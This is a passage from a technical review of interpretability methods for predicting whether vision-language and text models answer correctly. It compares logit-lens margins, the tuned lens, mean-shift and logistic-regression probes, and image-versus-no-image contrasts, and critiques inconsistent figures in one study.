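If the attention write contributes −0.5 and the MLP write +1.5, the margin grows by 1.0. The MLP write accounts for 150% of this net change, but 75% of the sum of the two absolute contributions. Readers therefore need to know how a reported share was calculated to interpret it. Mann and colleagues state only that they compare the "relative magnitudes" of the two parts of each layer's update. If this means vector lengths, the share may have little to do with the margin, since a long write at right angles to u leaves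 the margin unchanged.

Normalization complicates the division further. In these models it divides the hidden state by its overall size, r, and multiplies each entry by a fixed weight. With the weights folded into u, the margin becomes:

margin = (u · h) / r

Suppose u · h is 6 and r is 2, so the margin is 3. The attention write then adds 2 to u · h, and the MLP write leaves u · h unchanged but doubles r. The margin falls to 8/4, or 2, even though neither write moved u · h towards "No". Holding r fixed makes the contributions add up, but then they no longer describe the lens margin. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, also note that the additive reading of logits assumes no normalization.

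Dividing by the positive number r changes the size of the margin between two answers but not its sign, so the same answer still leads. The size is therefore hard to compare between layers or models.

### The trajectories in the VRP study

Mann and colleagues averaged the truth margin at each layer over POPE questions. They report the layer where the margins of right and wrong answers differ most and the layer where the margin itself is largest. They number layers from 0, so the last layer is 31 in LLaVA, 17 in PaliGemma and 27 in Qwen2-VL.

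| Model | Largest separation of right and wrong answers | Largest margin | MLP share at the peak | AUROC of the truth margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | layer 24 | +9.20 at layer 31 | 82.1% | 0.72 |
| PaliGemma-3B | layer 14 | +10.85 at layer 14 | 47.6% | 0.70 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | layer 27 | +8.40 at layer 27 | 68.2% | 0.63 |

In LLaVA, the margin stayed near zero through layer 16, and right and wrong answers began to separate around layer 21. PaliGemma's margin peaked at layer 14 and then partly declined. In Qwen2-VL, right and wrong answers separated, converged and separated again. The study calls the layer where the margins of right and wrong answers differ most the "visual-integration peak", but showing that the image takes effect there would require a comparison with runs that lack the image.

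Mann and colleagues' numbers for LLaVA contradict the heading over their plotted trajectories, "Truth margin grows monotonically across depth". They report +0.53 at layer 19, −0.85 to −2.27 over layers 21 to 28, +2.61 at layer 30 and +9.20 at layer 31. They label these as changes per layer, yet elsewhere they give +9.20 as the margin itself at layer 31. The margin does not grow steadily on either reading, but the numbers fit together better as margins. In that case, the reference answer is slightly ahead at layer 19, falls behind, and regains the lead in the last few layers.

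If the numbers are margins, the reference answer scored lower than another token on average at about layer 24, where right and wrong answers differed most. The two groups can differ widely even when both have negative average margins, such as −0.5 for right answers and −5 for wrong ones.

The attribution to MLP blocks has a similar problem. LLaVA's 82.1% MLP share is supposed to apply at layer 24, where separation peaks, but in the layer-by-layer account attention dominates layers 21 to 28 with a 72% share. The two figures cannot both describe layer 24 under the same rule. The broader claim that MLP writes build most of the margin also fails for PaliGemma, where their share is under half.

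### Why the truth margin cannot work as a monitor

Computing the truth margin requires the reference answer, and a system that had this answer could compare it directly with the model's. The truth margin can help researchers study how an answer forms on a benchmark, but it cannot flag errors in deployment. Comparing its AUROC with those of attention sharpness and output confidence is also unfair, because both are computed without the reference answer.

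For single-token answers under greedy decoding, the sign of the truth margin at the last layer gives the correctness label. The model outputs the token with the highest logit, so the margin is positive if that token is the reference answer and negative if it is not. Every correct answer therefore has a higher margin than every wrong one, and the AUROC is exactly 1.

An AUROC of 0.72 must then come from an earlier layer, or from a protocol in which the margin and the label refer to different things. Mann and colleagues do not specify the layer, but they describe the AUROCs as showing how well each model's peak predicts correctness. That description cannot be right for Qwen2-VL under greedy decoding, because its peak is at the last layer and its AUROC is 0.63. Mismatched tokens are one possible cause. If the model outputs "yes" in lower case, the study scores it as correct, but the truth margin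 for the token "Yes" is negative.

Even at an earlier layer, a truth margin can reach an AUROC of 0.72 without containing any information about correctness beyond the model's choice of answer. Suppose the leading answer at a middle layer matches the final answer 72% of the time, whether the final answer is right or wrong. If each question is scored 1 when the middle layer's leading answer is the reference answer and 0 otherwise, the AUROC is 0.72. It would measure only how often the middle layer's leading answer matches the final one.

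The decision margin D can be used without the reference answer, but at the last layer it adds almost nothing to output confidence. When "Yes" and "No" have nearly all the probability, confidence equals 1 / (1 + e^(−D)), so the two measures rank answers identically. Output confidence had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.55 on POPE, so any advantage of the decision margin would have to come from earlier layers or from how it changes between layers. Mann and colleagues do not report either.

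A small decision margin may indicate weak visual evidence even when the answer stays the same. Lan and colleagues took POPE questions about objects that were present and blacked out the object's pixels. Across seven models, the share of "Yes" answers was still between 67% and 94%, but the margins in favour of "Yes" shrank. When they replaced the object with an unrelated one, LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered "Yes" 63% of the time, and margins generally stayed above the level seen with no image, so the rest of the scene can support a wrong "Yes". Lan and colleagues did not test how well the margin separates right answers from wrong ones.

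### The dog-collar case

PaliGemma's wrong answer about the dog on the surfboard is the VRP study's main example of an error visible in the layers but not in the attention map. Using the logit lens, Mann and colleagues found that the right answer, "Yes", gained ground through layers 0 to 10 but then fell behind. By layer 14, the wrong answer, "No", led by 9.57, and the model answered "No" with a probability of 54.6%.

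The 9.57-logit lead and the final probability of 54.6% for "No" are hard to reconcile with the idea that layer 14 decided the answer. A lead of 9.57 logits corresponds to odds of about 14,000 to 1. If "Yes" received the remaining 45.4% of the final probability, "No" finished only 0.18 logits ahead, and "Yes" must have closed nearly all of the gap in the last three layers. Alternatively, much of the remaining probability may have gone to other tokens, such as lowercase "no".

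Calling the trajectory the suppression of a correct answer also requires knowing that the dog has a collar. The lens alone shows only that "Yes" rose and "No" then overtook it. Such a reversal would be a useful warning if it were more common before wrong answers than before right ones, but Mann and colleagues describe a single case and give no rates for either group.

### When a multiple-choice answer is settled

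Wiegreffe and colleagues examined more directly when an answer becomes fixed in text-only models. They used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding one from another. They ran each multiple-choice question twice, with the correct option at A in one run and B in the other. They then copied the hidden state at the last position from the B run into the A run, one layer at a time, and checked which letter the model favoured.

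On a simple colour-matching task, copying the state from before layer 24 of the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct left the answer at A. Copying it from layer 24 changed the answer to B, and later layers did not undo the change. With the logit lens, however, the largest increases for the chosen letter came at layers 26 and 29. The last position therefore held the decision a few layers before the lens showed it clearly.

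Wiegreffe and colleagues traced the decision mainly to attention in a few middle layers, and the later growth of the letter's probability to a small number of attention heads. The VRP study instead found large MLP shares. The task may explain part of the difference, because a model answering a multiple-choice question must retrieve a letter from the prompt, whereas the answer to a POPE question does not appear in the question.

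They also found that reversals can occur on the way to a correct answer. When the options had unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and a small Qwen model at first gave high logits to A, B, C and D, and switched to the labels in the prompt only in late layers. The analysis covered questions that the models answered correctly, so a monitor that treated every late change in the leading option as a warning would have flagged correct answers.

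*When Models Decide and When They Bind* looked for the decision earlier in the prompt, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A probe could identify the winning option right after the model had read the last option, before the word "Answer". When the researchers shuffled the letters but left the option texts in place, the probe at that point still found the position of the winning text but not its new letter. The letter became readable only in late layers, close to where the model had to output it.

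The hidden state right after the last option already contained information about the winning answer, but patching only the part of it that the probe used had almost no effect on the model's answer. Doing this at the final token before the answer had a strong effect.

LLaVA's margin stays near zero through layer 16, but the relevant information could already be present by then, either at another position or at the answer's position in a form that the lens cannot decode. The VRP study has some evidence for the second possibility, since a probe on LLaVA's hidden state at layer 17 predicted correctness with 82.3% accuracy, before the main rise in the margin.

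### What the logit lens gets wrong, and the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens produced few plausible predictions for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the small model OPT-125M. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the most recent input token.

Even where the lens gives sensible tokens, it can systematically favour some over others. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average distribution over tokens differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times larger than the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

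One source of error is replacing the later layers' additions with zero. If those layers add roughly the same vector to every hidden state, the output matrix depends on that vector being there. The directions that represent particular tokens can also shift from layer to layer, and a few very large entries in the hidden state can distort the result.

The tuned lens corrects for this by learning an adjustment for each layer:

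TunedLens(h_ℓ) = W · Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The vector b_ℓ approximates the average of what later layers add, and the matrix A_ℓ converts the layer's representation to the final layer's format. Belrose and colleagues trained both to make the lens's predictions match the model's final predictions on ordinary text as closely as possible. The training uses no correctness labels, so the tuned lens estimates what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct.

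The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better. To check that the tuned lens relied on information the model uses, Belrose and colleagues removed directions from the hidden states of Pythia 410M and measured the effect on both the lens and the model. The two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89 at layer 18.

The tuned lens also shows a clear case of right answers that lead partway through the model and lose later. Models received worked examples with wrong labels, followed by a new question about how two sentences relate. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. The models were presumably following the pattern of the wrong examples, which would explain the late loss.

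The choice of lens can reverse a conclusion about when answers settle. Belrose and colleagues measured each question's prediction depth, the number of layers after which the leading answer stops changing, and compared it with how late in training the model learned the question. On a paraphrase-detection task, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on 8 of 11 tasks.

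Bias of this kind could also lower the AUROCs in the VRP study, which used the plain logit lens. Suppose the lens adds 2 logits to "Yes" at some layer on every question. The truth margin then rises by 2 when "Yes" is right and falls by 2 when "No" is right. On POPE, where each answer is right half the time, the average margin stays the same, but the questions' ranking by margin changes. The AUROC could therefore fall even though the hidden states contain the same information.

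A tuned lens for LLaVA would be a feasible check. Belrose and colleagues trained one on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a version fine-tuned for conversation, with little loss of accuracy. LLaVA's decoder is a smaller Vicuna, but its further training on images might require a new lens.

### Predicting correctness from the lens without the reference answer

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested lens features that a monitor could use without knowing the correct answer. At each layer, they measured how uncertain the lens's prediction was, how highly the lens ranked the token that the model went on to output, and how much probability it gave that token. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict correctness from these features, using the reference answers only to create the labels.

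Across six text models, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, and from 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. These results suggest that provisional answers contain information about correctness, and they avoid the circularity of the truth margin. The training and test questions came from the same benchmark, so the results do not show whether a classifier would work on different material.

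Entropy and cross-entropy at the final layer were the most important individual features in the TriviaQA analysis. In every model, however, classifiers that used only the inner layers had higher AUROCs than classifiers that used only the final layer. The inner layers may contain information that the final output lacks. They also supply many more features than a single layer, and the comparison does not separate the effect of having more features from the effect of depth.

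In the three models for which Liu and colleagues tested both lenses, the tuned lens had slightly lower AUROCs than the logit lens on both benchmarks. This is compatible with the tuned lens's advantages elsewhere, because a trained classifier can learn a separate threshold for each feature at each layer, which compensates for a constant bias. A researcher who reads a raw margin as evidence of the model's current choice doesn't have this correction.

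Liu and colleagues applied the logit lens before and after each MLP block to measure how much the block changed the prediction. Classifiers trained on these changes had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.77 on TriviaQA but only 0.54 to 0.56 on MMLU. The changes therefore helped predict correctness when models had to produce a fact in their own words, but barely helped when they had to choose a letter. POPE also asks for a choice between fixed answers, so a large MLP share in the margin's growth is weak evidence that MLP blocks determine whether the answer is right.

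### Rotated text as a hard case

The margin can also conflict with other readouts of the same hidden state. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave images of short strings to vision-language models and asked what each string would read after a 180-degree rotation. For example, "6b" becomes "q9". Qwen3.5-VL-9B correctly read 96.2% of the original strings, and the same share of the rotated strings when shown them. When shown only the original, it predicted the rotated string correctly 2.3% of the time.

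Wang and colleagues compared the model's hidden state during this prediction task with its hidden states in three other conditions: reading the rotated image, reading the rotated image with a prompt that also mentioned the rotation, and predicting the rotation from typed text. The prediction state was closest to the one from the rotated image with the matching prompt, which might suggest that the model had worked out the rotated string.

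The margin between the rotated and original strings, measured with the logit lens, favoured the original in late layers, in line with the model's wrong answers. The rotated string did not lead for a stable majority of examples at any stage.

These results are compatible because distance compares whole hidden states, while a margin depends on a single direction in them. For example, the states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but they lead to opposite answers if the sign of the second number decides between the two.

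The small distance is weak evidence that the model had computed the rotated string, because the closest condition also shared the most with the prediction task. Both used an image and a prompt about rotation. The three comparisons also did not include the model reading the original image, and the prediction state might have been even closer to that. A more direct test would be to train a probe to identify the rotated string and apply it to the prediction state.

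The margin also has weaknesses in this case. One version compares only the first token of each string, which fails when both strings start with the same token, as "6b9" and its rotation "6q9" can. The other averages the logits of all of each string's tokens at a single position, although the model would normally predict the second token only after writing the first. Both versions also require the researcher to supply the two strings in advance. A monitor could get the original string by prompting the model to transcribe the image, but it would need to work out the rotated string itself.

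## The geometry that separates correct from incorrect states

The logit margin between two answers depends on a single direction in the hidden state, which the output matrix fixes. Researchers can instead learn a direction by comparing hidden states from correct and wrong cases. Probes that do this had the highest AUROCs of any readout in the VRP study. Studies of text models describe in more detail what such a direction consists of, but most use labels for supplied texts rather than for the model's own answers.

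### Class means, spread and separation

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and "geometry" here means where groups of these points lie. The average of all the states in a group is its class mean, or centroid. The mean shift is the vector from one class mean to the other:

δ = μ_correct − μ_wrong

The length of δ is hard to interpret without knowing how widely the states scatter around their centroids. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) therefore divided the distance between the two centroids by the spread within each class. In three text models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this ratio rose through the early layers and levelled off in the middle to late layers.

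The ratio can be tiny even when the classes are easy to tell apart. Suppose each of the 4,096 numbers has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the class means differ by 1.4 in the first number only. A typical state lies about 64 units from its class mean (the square root of 4,096), so the ratio is about 0.02. Along the first number, however, the means are 1.4 standard deviations apart. This standardized separation, known as Cohen's d, is what matters for a classifier:

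d = (mean score of correct − mean score of wrong) / (standard deviation within a class)

If the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, d determines the AUROC. Measured in standard deviations, the gap between a random correct score and a random wrong one is also normal, with mean d and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the chance that this gap is positive:

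AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For d = 1.4, d/√2 is 0.99 and the AUROC is about 0.84.

Researchers can also group states by answer. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) computes a centroid for each answer. The centroid for "Argentina" is the average state over all training questions that the model answered with "Argentina", rightly or wrongly. A state's position relative to these centroids is associated with which answer the model will give, whereas δ is meant to capture whether that answer is right.

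*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) gave four text models the same queries with either a correct or an incorrect next token, and compared the resulting displacements across layers. The displacements stayed nearly identical in length while the angle between them grew, so a readout based on length alone would have missed the difference. The effect was absent below 1.6 billion parameters, but something other than size could explain that threshold, since the comparison included only four models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters.

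### From the mean shift to logistic regression

A simple way to classify a new state h is to check which class mean is nearer. Expanding the squared distances gives:

|h − μ_wrong|² − |h − μ_correct|² = 2 δ · h + constant

Ranking states by how much nearer they are to the correct mean than to the incorrect mean gives the same order as ranking them by the mean-shift score, δ · h.

The mean-shift score takes no account of how noisy each direction is. Fisher's linear discriminant looks for the weights w that make the gap between the class means as large as possible relative to the spread along w. It maximizes:

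(w · δ)² / (wᵀ Σ w)

The matrix Σ is the within-class covariance, which measures how much each number varies and how pairs of numbers vary together. The maximum is at w = Σ⁻¹δ or any multiple of it.

An example with two numbers shows why Fisher's weights can be much better than the mean shift. Suppose the class means differ by 1 in the first number and are equal in the second. Within each class, both numbers are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.8. Then the mean shift is δ = (1, 0), while Fisher's weights are proportional to (1, −0.8).

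| Score | d | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First number alone (the mean shift) | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Second number alone | 0 | 0.50 |
| First number minus 0.8 times the second (Fisher) | 1.67 | 0.88 |

The second number is useless alone, but it shares much of its noise with the first, so subtracting it from the first gives a more informative number.

Logistic regression fits w to the labels without estimating Σ. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the log-odds that a state h belongs to the correct class are linear in h, with weights Σ⁻¹δ, so logistic regression finds Fisher's direction given enough data.

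Regularized logistic regression adds a penalty of λ|w|², which discourages large weights. When the penalty is very strong, the weights are close to zero and every state gets nearly the same predicted probability p, the share of correct cases among the n examples. Setting the gradient to zero gives:

2λw = Σᵢ (yᵢ − p) hᵢ = n p (1 − p) δ

Here yᵢ is the label of example i, and Σᵢ is a sum over examples. The weights are now proportional to δ, so logistic regression with a very strong penalty becomes the mean-shift score. If the classes are normally distributed, weakening the penalty moves the weights towards Fisher's direction. All three methods give the same weight direction if the within-class spread is equal in every direction, or if δ lies along a principal axis of the spread.

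Fisher's method is difficult to apply to hidden states because the covariance of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate. Shrinkage discriminant analysis makes the estimate more stable by mixing it with a multiple of the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. With full shrinkage, the result is again the mean shift.

### The mean-shift study

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compared these methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. They used 4,135 texts from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, and two sets of dialogues, HaluEval-Dialogue (20,000 texts) and FaithDial (5,848). Each text contained either a factual or a hallucinated response. They took the hidden state at the last token, trained on four fifths of the texts and tested on the rest, rotating until every text had been tested.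 The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression after removing the mean shift | 0.499 |
| Mean shift alone | 0.834 |
| Mean shift and four other directions | 0.891 |
| Shrinkage discriminant analysis | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Regularized logistic regression | 0.952 |

A single direction therefore separates correct from incorrect states well, with AUROCs from 0.802 to 0.874 across the nine combinations. The separation d averaged 1.52, which gives a predicted AUROC of 0.86 under the normal formula, close to the observed 0.834. The prediction is closest for Mistral on HaluEval-Dialogue, where d = 1.63 gives 0.875 and the observed value is 0.874. For Llama on TruthfulQA, d = 1.68 gives 0.88, but the observed value is 0.815. TruthfulQA is the smallest dataset, so chance differences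 make up more of its estimated mean shift δ. These differences would inflate d if it was calculated on the same texts used to estimate δ.

Logistic regression would fall to chance in this test on any data, although Lee and colleagues interpret the fall to 0.499 as confirmation that the mean shift is necessary for detection. Removing δ from the training states makes the two class means equal, so weights of zero satisfy the gradient equation above. Because the logistic loss has no separate local minima, no other weights fit the training data better. The other directions could still help detection, just as the second number in the earlier example had an AUROC of 0.50 alone but raised the combined AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88.

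Shrinkage discriminant analysis closes about 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952, using only the class means and a stabilized covariance. Most of the improvement over the mean shift therefore seems to come from cancelling correlated noise. A small neural network differed from regularized logistic regression by at most 0.002 in any combination, so a curved boundary offered no advantage here.

The benefit of regularization is less certain. On TruthfulQA, each training set has about 3,300 texts, fewer than the 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions of a hidden state, so some form of regularization should matter. But the paper reports an AUROC for unregularized regression of 0.928 in its main comparison and 0.950 in another table. If 0.950 is correct, the penalty would add almost nothing.

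Lee and colleagues also found that δ accounts for less than 3% of the total variance in the hidden states, so methods that search for the directions of greatest variance can easily miss it. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, they altered Qwen's hidden states at layer 18 while it answered multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions. Pushing the states towards the hallucinated side made the answers less truthful, and removing the component along δ made them more truthful.

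### Supplied texts and the model's own answers

The labels in the mean-shift study apply to factual and hallucinated responses supplied by the datasets. The model reads these responses and never answers the questions itself, so the AUROC of 0.952 measures how well its hidden states distinguish the two kinds of text, not how well they predict the model's own errors.

When each question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, anything specific to the question cancels out of δ, the difference between the class means. If the model instead answers each question once, the question falls into only one class, and δ can then include differences between easy and hard questions, or between topics the model knows well and badly.

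A small pilot by Lee and colleagues suggests that the mean shift computed from supplied answers can be unrelated to the one computed from a model's own answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 817 TruthfulQA questions, 447 factually and 370 with hallucinations. A probe on supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.943, but the mean shift from supplied answers scored only 0.477 on the model's own. The two mean shifts were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.095. Servedio et al. (2025) raise the same general concern, that findings from synthetic datasets may not carry over to text that a model generates itself.

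A model's own errors may also not form a single group. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that the hidden states of hallucinations that drew on associations with the subject largely overlapped with those of factual outputs, while hallucinations without such associations formed separate clusters. If 40% of a model's errors were perfectly separable from correct answers and the other 60% were indistinguishable from them, the best possible AUROC would be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, even with more training examples.

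A direction for correctness may also not exist. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) contrasts correctness with refusal. The model decides whether to refuse, so its late hidden states must encode that decision, but correctness is a relation between the output and the world, which the model need not represent. In that study, hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over prompt features.

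### A direction from fifty questions

Armstrong and colleagues estimated a mean shift from only fifty questions, each with one correct answer and several wrong ones. They scaled every hidden state to length 1, subtracted the average state of the wrong answers from the state of the correct one for each question, and averaged the fifty differences. Scoring a new candidate answer then takes one run of the model and one dot product.

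Subtracting the states for wrong answers is essential. Armstrong and colleagues also tried subtracting the state for the question alone. The resulting direction was more consistent across questions, but it mostly captured the presence of an answer, whether right or wrong. In Gemma-2-2B, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, was 27.6%, compared with 66.5% for the contrastive direction.

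A logistic regression trained on the same fifty questions matched the contrastive direction to within 2.1 percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the mean captures all the information fifty examples provide for separating correct from incorrect answers. This is compatible with the large gap that Lee and colleagues found between the two methods, because 200 hidden states (fifty questions with four answers each) are far too few to estimate how the thousands of numbers in each state vary together. With thousands of texts, logistic regression can use those correlations.

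Armstrong and colleagues tested the direction as an error detector by scoring 1,999 question-and-answer pairs from ARC-Challenge with Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The direction's AUROC was 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the log-probability of the answer. The average scores of right and wrong answers differed by 0.034, with a standard deviation of about 0.048. This gives a Cohen's d of about 0.7, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.69 if the scores are normally distributed.

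The paper also claims that the correct answer outscored all three alternatives on 69.3% of questions, but this seems to confuse two measures. An AUROC compares one correct answer with one wrong answer, which is an easier test than beating three at once. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model picks the right option 61.1% of the time. Chance on this task would be 25%, not the 33.3% the paper gives.

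Directions from different tasks were nearly orthogonal. Armstrong and colleagues compared directions from ARC-Challenge, MMLU biology questions, and TruthfulQA in five models. Most cosines were below 0.17 in absolute value, and the largest was 0.31. Lee and colleagues found cosines of 0.08 to 0.15 between their three datasets, but about 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA with different topics. They take this as evidence that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. But the two halves also share a format and a source, so the directions may instead reflect how each dataset was written.

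Two nearly orthogonal directions can still produce correlated scores, because hidden states vary much more along some directions than others. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ARC and MMLU directions had a cosine below 0.16, yet the ARC direction outperformed log-probability scoring by about 20 percentage points on MMLU biology. Noise can also lower the cosine, since two estimates of the same direction from fifty questions each would not align perfectly.

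Armstrong and colleagues argue that hidden states contain information about correctness that is lost in the model's output. Their main evidence is that the direction selected better answers than log-probability did. For Qwen-2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, for example, the direction scored 80.0% and log-probability scored 48%. The gains were largest on TruthfulQA, at about 38 to 52 percentage points.

A weak baseline could explain much of this advantage. The study scored each candidate's text separately by its average log-probability, which depends on the answer's wording as well as its correctness. Showing the model all four options together would have let it compare them. The AUROC of 0.578 comes from the same kind of baseline, so the gap between it and 0.693 is weak evidence that hidden states are more informative than the output.

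### The VRP probes and figures that do not fit

The VRP study labels the models' own answers, unlike the text-model studies. The table compares Mann and colleagues' best-layer probes with output confidence (in parentheses).

| Model | POPE | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.956 (0.541) | 0.745 (0.559) | 0.721 (0.563) |
| PaliGemma-3B | 0.738 (0.554) | 0.795 (0.892) | 0.806 (0.859) |
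| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.971 (0.532) | 0.778 (0.892) | 0.852 (0.774) |

The very high scores occur only on POPE. On the other two benchmarks, the probes score from 0.72 to 0.85, and output confidence scores higher in three of six cases. Combining the last five layers barely changed the POPE results, which were 0.957, 0.752 and 0.970 in the May paper.

Mann and colleagues attribute PaliGemma's lower score on POPE to its shallower decoder and earlier use of the image, which would leave right and wrong answers less separated in late layers. But the probe could use any layer, so if the answers separated earlier, it should have scored well at an earlier layer. The explanation works only if no single PaliGemma layer separates the answers well, and it gives no reason to expect that.

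The results for LLaVA-Bench, which has 90 open-ended prompts, are unreliable. In the June paper, Mann and colleagues report probe AUROCs of 0.956, 0.738 and 0.971 for the three models, exactly the same as their POPE values. An 80/20 split would leave only 18 LLaVA-Bench answers for testing, and three exact matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The May paper instead reports a probe AUROC of 0.834 for PaliGemma on LLaVA-Bench, compared with 0.811 for output confidence.

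This also affects the May paper's summary that the probe beat output confidence in 7 of 12 comparisons. The probe wins six in the table above. In the May paper, the probe is ahead on LLaVA-Bench for both LLaVA and PaliGemma, which brings its total to at least eight wins.

A larger discrepancy concerns LLaVA's last layer, layer 31, which the May paper recommends as the starting point for a LLaVA monitor. Both papers report that a linear probe on that layer's hidden state had an AUROC of only 0.620 on POPE. Either the best probe was also at layer 31, in which case two probes on the same layer differ by 0.336 in AUROC, or it was at another layer and the recommendation is wrong.

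The type of probe might explain the difference. The May paper describes the best probe as linear, but the June paper describes the dense probe as an MLP, which can learn curved boundaries. On yes/no questions this could matter a great deal. Suppose a hidden state contained one number for whether the object is present and another for the model's answer:

| Object | Answer | State | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
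| Present | Yes | (1, 1) | yes |
| Absent | No | (−1, −1) | yes |
| Present | No | (1, −1) | no |
| Absent | Yes | (−1, 1) | no |

If the four cases are equally common, both class means are at (0, 0), so the mean shift is zero and logistic regression does no better than chance. An MLP could separate the classes perfectly, because the product of the two numbers is positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones.

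A linear probe can succeed on POPE only if the hidden state has a further direction that differs between right and wrong answers, or if the four cases (right and wrong "Yes" and "No" answers) are unbalanced. For example, if most errors are false "Yes" answers, a probe can beat chance just by detecting "Yes". An AUROC of 0.956 from a linear probe would therefore be much stronger evidence for a correctness direction than the same score from an MLP. Running linear and MLP probes at every layer, and separately for "Yes" and "No" answers, would show which explanation applies.

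### At what depth correctness is readable

The VRP study concludes that correctness becomes readable late in the network. Counting layers from 1, its recommended layers are 32 of 32 for LLaVA, 16 of 18 for PaliGemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen2-VL. In text models, probes work best much nearer the middle. For each study, the table gives the range of best layers for linear probes across three natural-language datasets.

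| Text model | Lee and colleagues | Aiersilan |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12–14 of 32 | 13–17 of 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 14–16 of 32 | 14–18 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 of 28 | 19–20 of 28 |

The two studies agree even though Aiersilan compressed instruction-tuned versions of the models to 4 bits per weight and used only 400 texts per dataset, while Lee and colleagues used base models and thousands of texts. Armstrong and colleagues also found the best layers between 56% and 70% of the way through five models.

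These peaks are fairly flat, though. In the mean-shift study, average AUROC was 0.941 when always using the middle layer and 0.918 when always using the last, compared with 0.952 for the best layer in each case. Aiersilan estimated that using a fixed middle layer would lower AUROC by at most 0.02. A difference of several layers between two studies may therefore mean little, and the best layer isn't necessarily where the model computes whether a statement is true.

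The peaks for supplied and generated answers can also be expected to differ. After a model reads a supplied answer, its last layers are preparing the token that comes next, and information about the answer may fade. Those layers are preparing the answer itself when the model is about to generate one, so a late peak for generated answers would be consistent with a middle peak for supplied ones.

The VRP study has little evidence that probe performance peaks in late layers. For LLaVA, Mann and colleagues report a probe accuracy of 82.3% at layer 17, just past the middle, and 86.3% at layer 29. If both figures come from a POPE test set of 200 answers, each has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the improvement could be largely chance. The last-layer AUROC of 0.620 suggests that linearly readable information declines at the end, since an accuracy of 82.3% would correspond to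 an AUROC of about 0.90 if the classes were balanced and normally distributed. Mann and colleagues report accuracies for only a few layers, and a full curve of probe AUROC by layer would test the claim much better.

### Comparing runs with and without the image

In a vision-language model, researchers can also measure how far the image moves the hidden state. Long and colleagues do this in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025), where "language prior" means the tendency to answer from patterns in text instead of from the picture. They run the model on the same question with and without the image and compare the two hidden states at each layer:

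D_ℓ = distance between h_ℓ (image and question) and h_ℓ (question alone)

The visual integration point is the layer at which the image begins to change the hidden state substantially. Total visual integration combines the distances from that layer onward to measure how strongly the image influences the model, and neither quantity requires the reference answer.

The distance between the states with and without the image measures how much the image changes the state, but not whether the change favors the right answer. Suppose the state without the image is (0, 0), the image moves it to either (3, 1) or (3, −1), and the sign of the second number decides between "Yes" and "No". The distance is about 3.16 in both cases, although one answer is right and the other wrong. A model can use the image heavily and still mistake a shadow for a dog, or ignore a photograph of a kitchen and still be right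 that it contains a sink.

A small distance could still be a useful warning on questions that cannot be answered without the picture. On adversarial POPE questions, a model that relies on which objects normally appear together will often wrongly answer "Yes". Testing whether the distance predicts such errors would require correctness labels, which the VRP study used to test its own readouts.

The same comparison of hidden states with and without the image could show whether LLaVA integrates the image at layer 24, where Mann and colleagues place the "visual-integration peak". Long and colleagues included LLaVA-1.5-7B among their nine models. If LLaVA's hidden states with and without the image differ strongly well before layer 24, the VRP peak marks a late stage in choosing the answer rather than the point where visual information arrives.

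## Sparse late-layer units and what removing them shows

The best probe for LLaVA uses a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. If a few of those numbers held most of the information about correctness, researchers could build a smaller monitor and delete those numbers to test whether the model relies on them. Mann and colleagues conclude that LLaVA depends on a small, fragile group of units near its output, while PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL spread the same function widely, but the evidence for this contrast is only a few changed answers.

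In the VRP study, a unit is one entry of the hidden state. Several studies of text models instead examine MLP neurons, which are the intermediate values inside an MLP block and far outnumber the entries of the hidden state.

### How an L1 penalty selects units

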